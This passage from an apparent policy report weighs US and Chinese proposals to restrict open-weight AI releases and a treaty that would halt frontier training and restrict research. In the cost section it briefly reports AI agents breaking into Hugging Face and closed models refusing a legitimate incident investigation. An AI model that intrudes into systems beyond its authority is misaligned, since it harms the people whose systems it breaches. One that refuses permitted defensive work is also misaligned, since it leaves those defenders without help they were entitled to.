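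Others wanted the United States to publish more. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) called for a national effort to develop safer open-weight models so that China would not control the field. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggested letting any model into the American market if it passed tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

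Congress was also considering giving the government power to stop releases. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a draft bill to include this power and a legal duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three more bills that were under discussion by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

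The MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because developers of advanced models would need approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the executive order of June 2026 made cooperation voluntary. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. Two days before this comparison appeared, a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

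The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, citing Reuters, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their AI models. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, reports that the talks also dealt with penalties for leaks and theft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the proposals extended to training data and chip designs.

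Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation in July, only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. The options under discussion ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Uren suspected that frequent releases of highly capable open-weight models were coming to an end, but Moonshot published K3's weights three days after Uren wrote this and K3.1 Pro's in November.

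| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on papers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| US export exemption for published material | In force | Leaves most published papers, code and weights outside export controls |
| January 2025 rule on model weights | Issued but not enforced | Covers only some closed models |
| June 2026 executive order | Signed, with voluntary participation | Lets companies work with the government before deploying frontier models |
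| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would let the Commerce Secretary block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Would require approval before a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Would let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| Chinese limits on foreign access | Reported discussions in mid-2026 | Might keep future Chinese models inside China |

### Restricting research during a halt

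The proposals in Washington would mainly affect finished models. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main reason is that better methods would slowly defeat the monitoring of chips. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then after two and a half years the work of 16 H100s would take:

16 ÷ 3^2.5 ≈ 1 H100.

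A few years later, an ordinary home computer might be enough. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's own machines, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also worry that an advance as big as the transformer could arrive with little warning, and that an entirely different approach to AI could need far fewer chips.

The proposed treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Researchers could still work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone training a model with an amount of computing between the treaty's two limits would have to use approved methods, perhaps from a list. An unfamiliar algorithm in the training code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

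Scher describes how inspectors could check compliance with such rules. Organisations and researchers whose permitted work comes close to the forbidden kind would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. Software could do much of the checking to reduce delays. This would be a large change for a field where people often post code publicly while still working on it. Scher cites two precedents, the "born secret" rule and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

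Registration would avoid the main difficulty of the bird flu case, because reviewers would see a project before anyone had results to leak. It would not stop someone who ignored the rules and posted a forbidden method anonymously. But inspectors could read the post too, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work. They could then look for the method in the code that people submit for training on monitored clusters. Anyone who wanted to use the method without being detected would need hidden chips, and there would usually be few of those.

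Scher also recommends that AI companies protect the algorithms and training data they have not published. This would delay secret projects at first, but Scher concedes that it would not provide "ongoing assurance" that those projects had made no progress.

Suppose a company keeps a method secret, and a hidden government team would need two years to rediscover it. The secrecy is useful for those two years, but after that, other governments can't infer from it whether the team has succeeded. The team might also have stolen the method in the first month, since a few lines of text may be enough to convey it. Secrecy can give other governments more time to learn about the team, but they would still have to do so through informants, intelligence or traces of its chips.

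The weights most worth withholding are probably those of models that can do AI research with little human help, since anyone rebuilding with them would not need to find experts. Scher lists limits on releasing such weights as a possible safeguard, but warns that companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. These limits would have to start before the halt, because a model that a company publishes in the last month before a treaty is as permanent as one from 2023. Filtering the training data offers less protection, judging by how much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability survived it.

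Scher warns that governments could also abuse the restrictions to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Narrow definitions and international oversight would reduce that risk, but someone would still decide which results scientists may publish.

### What withholding would cost

Outside researchers would lose material they could use to make AI safer. They need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and the companies behind the July letter argue that a broad community finds flaws that a single developer misses. Existing models would stay available, however, so researchers could study K3.1 Pro for years under a halt. Developers could also give selected outsiders access to newer closed models, although they may avoid choosing their harshest critics.

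Restrictions on papers are harder to defend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on human preferences partly to make AI safer, and the same technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A reviewer who saw such a paper during a halt would have to choose between withholding a safety method and helping people who were trying to rebuild the halted technology. Governments could share the most sensitive results among approved laboratories, but the bird flu case shows how hard it is to decide who should receive them and to set up a system for sharing them. Some useful safety work would probably go unpublished.

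Defenders against cyberattacks would also lose a useful tool. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards got in the way because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Uren reports that it finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending sensitive data to another company. Closed developers could avoid this problem by giving verified defenders versions with fewer safeguards, which Hugging Face evidently did not have when it needed them. They would have to do so quickly, and for small firms as well as large ones.

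Countries without leading AI companies would depend more on foreign suppliers. NTIA found that open weights bring less wealthy organisations into AI research and reduce the control of a few large developers. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly argues that European governments and companies can host, audit and modify an open model without relying on a foreign provider. The sudden shutdown of Fable 5 gives them good reason to want that independence.

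The dependence would be less serious if the leaders also stopped development. Under a halt, Kenya or Brazil could keep using K3.1 Pro, and closed models would not pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues would also offer states that join access to AI infrastructure, though this would be another form of dependence. If the leaders stopped publishing but kept building better models, countries limited to K3.1 Pro would keep falling further behind and would have little reason to support the policy.

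Critics of closed AI fear that a few companies or governments will control a technology that everyone else needs. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave that power with between one and ten people. This is a reasonable defence of a halt, since their treaty would stop anyone from building such a system, but it does not justify secrecy alone. A government that banned open weights but let its own companies keep developing closed models would concentrate power further and gain much less safety than a halt would provide.

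The best-supported objection is that releases would move elsewhere. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". Chinese laboratories already publish most of the best open-weight models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that the United States could lose users and influence over technical standards. MacCarthy replies that a ban could still reach American platforms and cloud services, but that would not stop a rebuilder abroad from downloading K3.1 Pro's successor from a Chinese server, and the encryption controls failed for much the same reason.

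A limit on new weights would work only if at least the United States and China took part. Beijing's reported discussions suggest that it might accept one, since it too may not want foreigners or criminals to have its most capable models. However, a limit on exports would still let Chinese and American companies train such models for use at home.

A halt to training models with more than 10^24 FLOP would solve part of this problem without a rule about publication, because there would be few new frontier weights to publish. The main risk would then come from closed models that companies had finished before the halt. Claude Fable 5.2 and any better models still inside the laboratories would remain on their owners' servers, and one leak, theft or deliberate release could help people rebuild frontier AI more than years of secret research would. A treaty would have to keep those weights secure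 for as long as it lasted.
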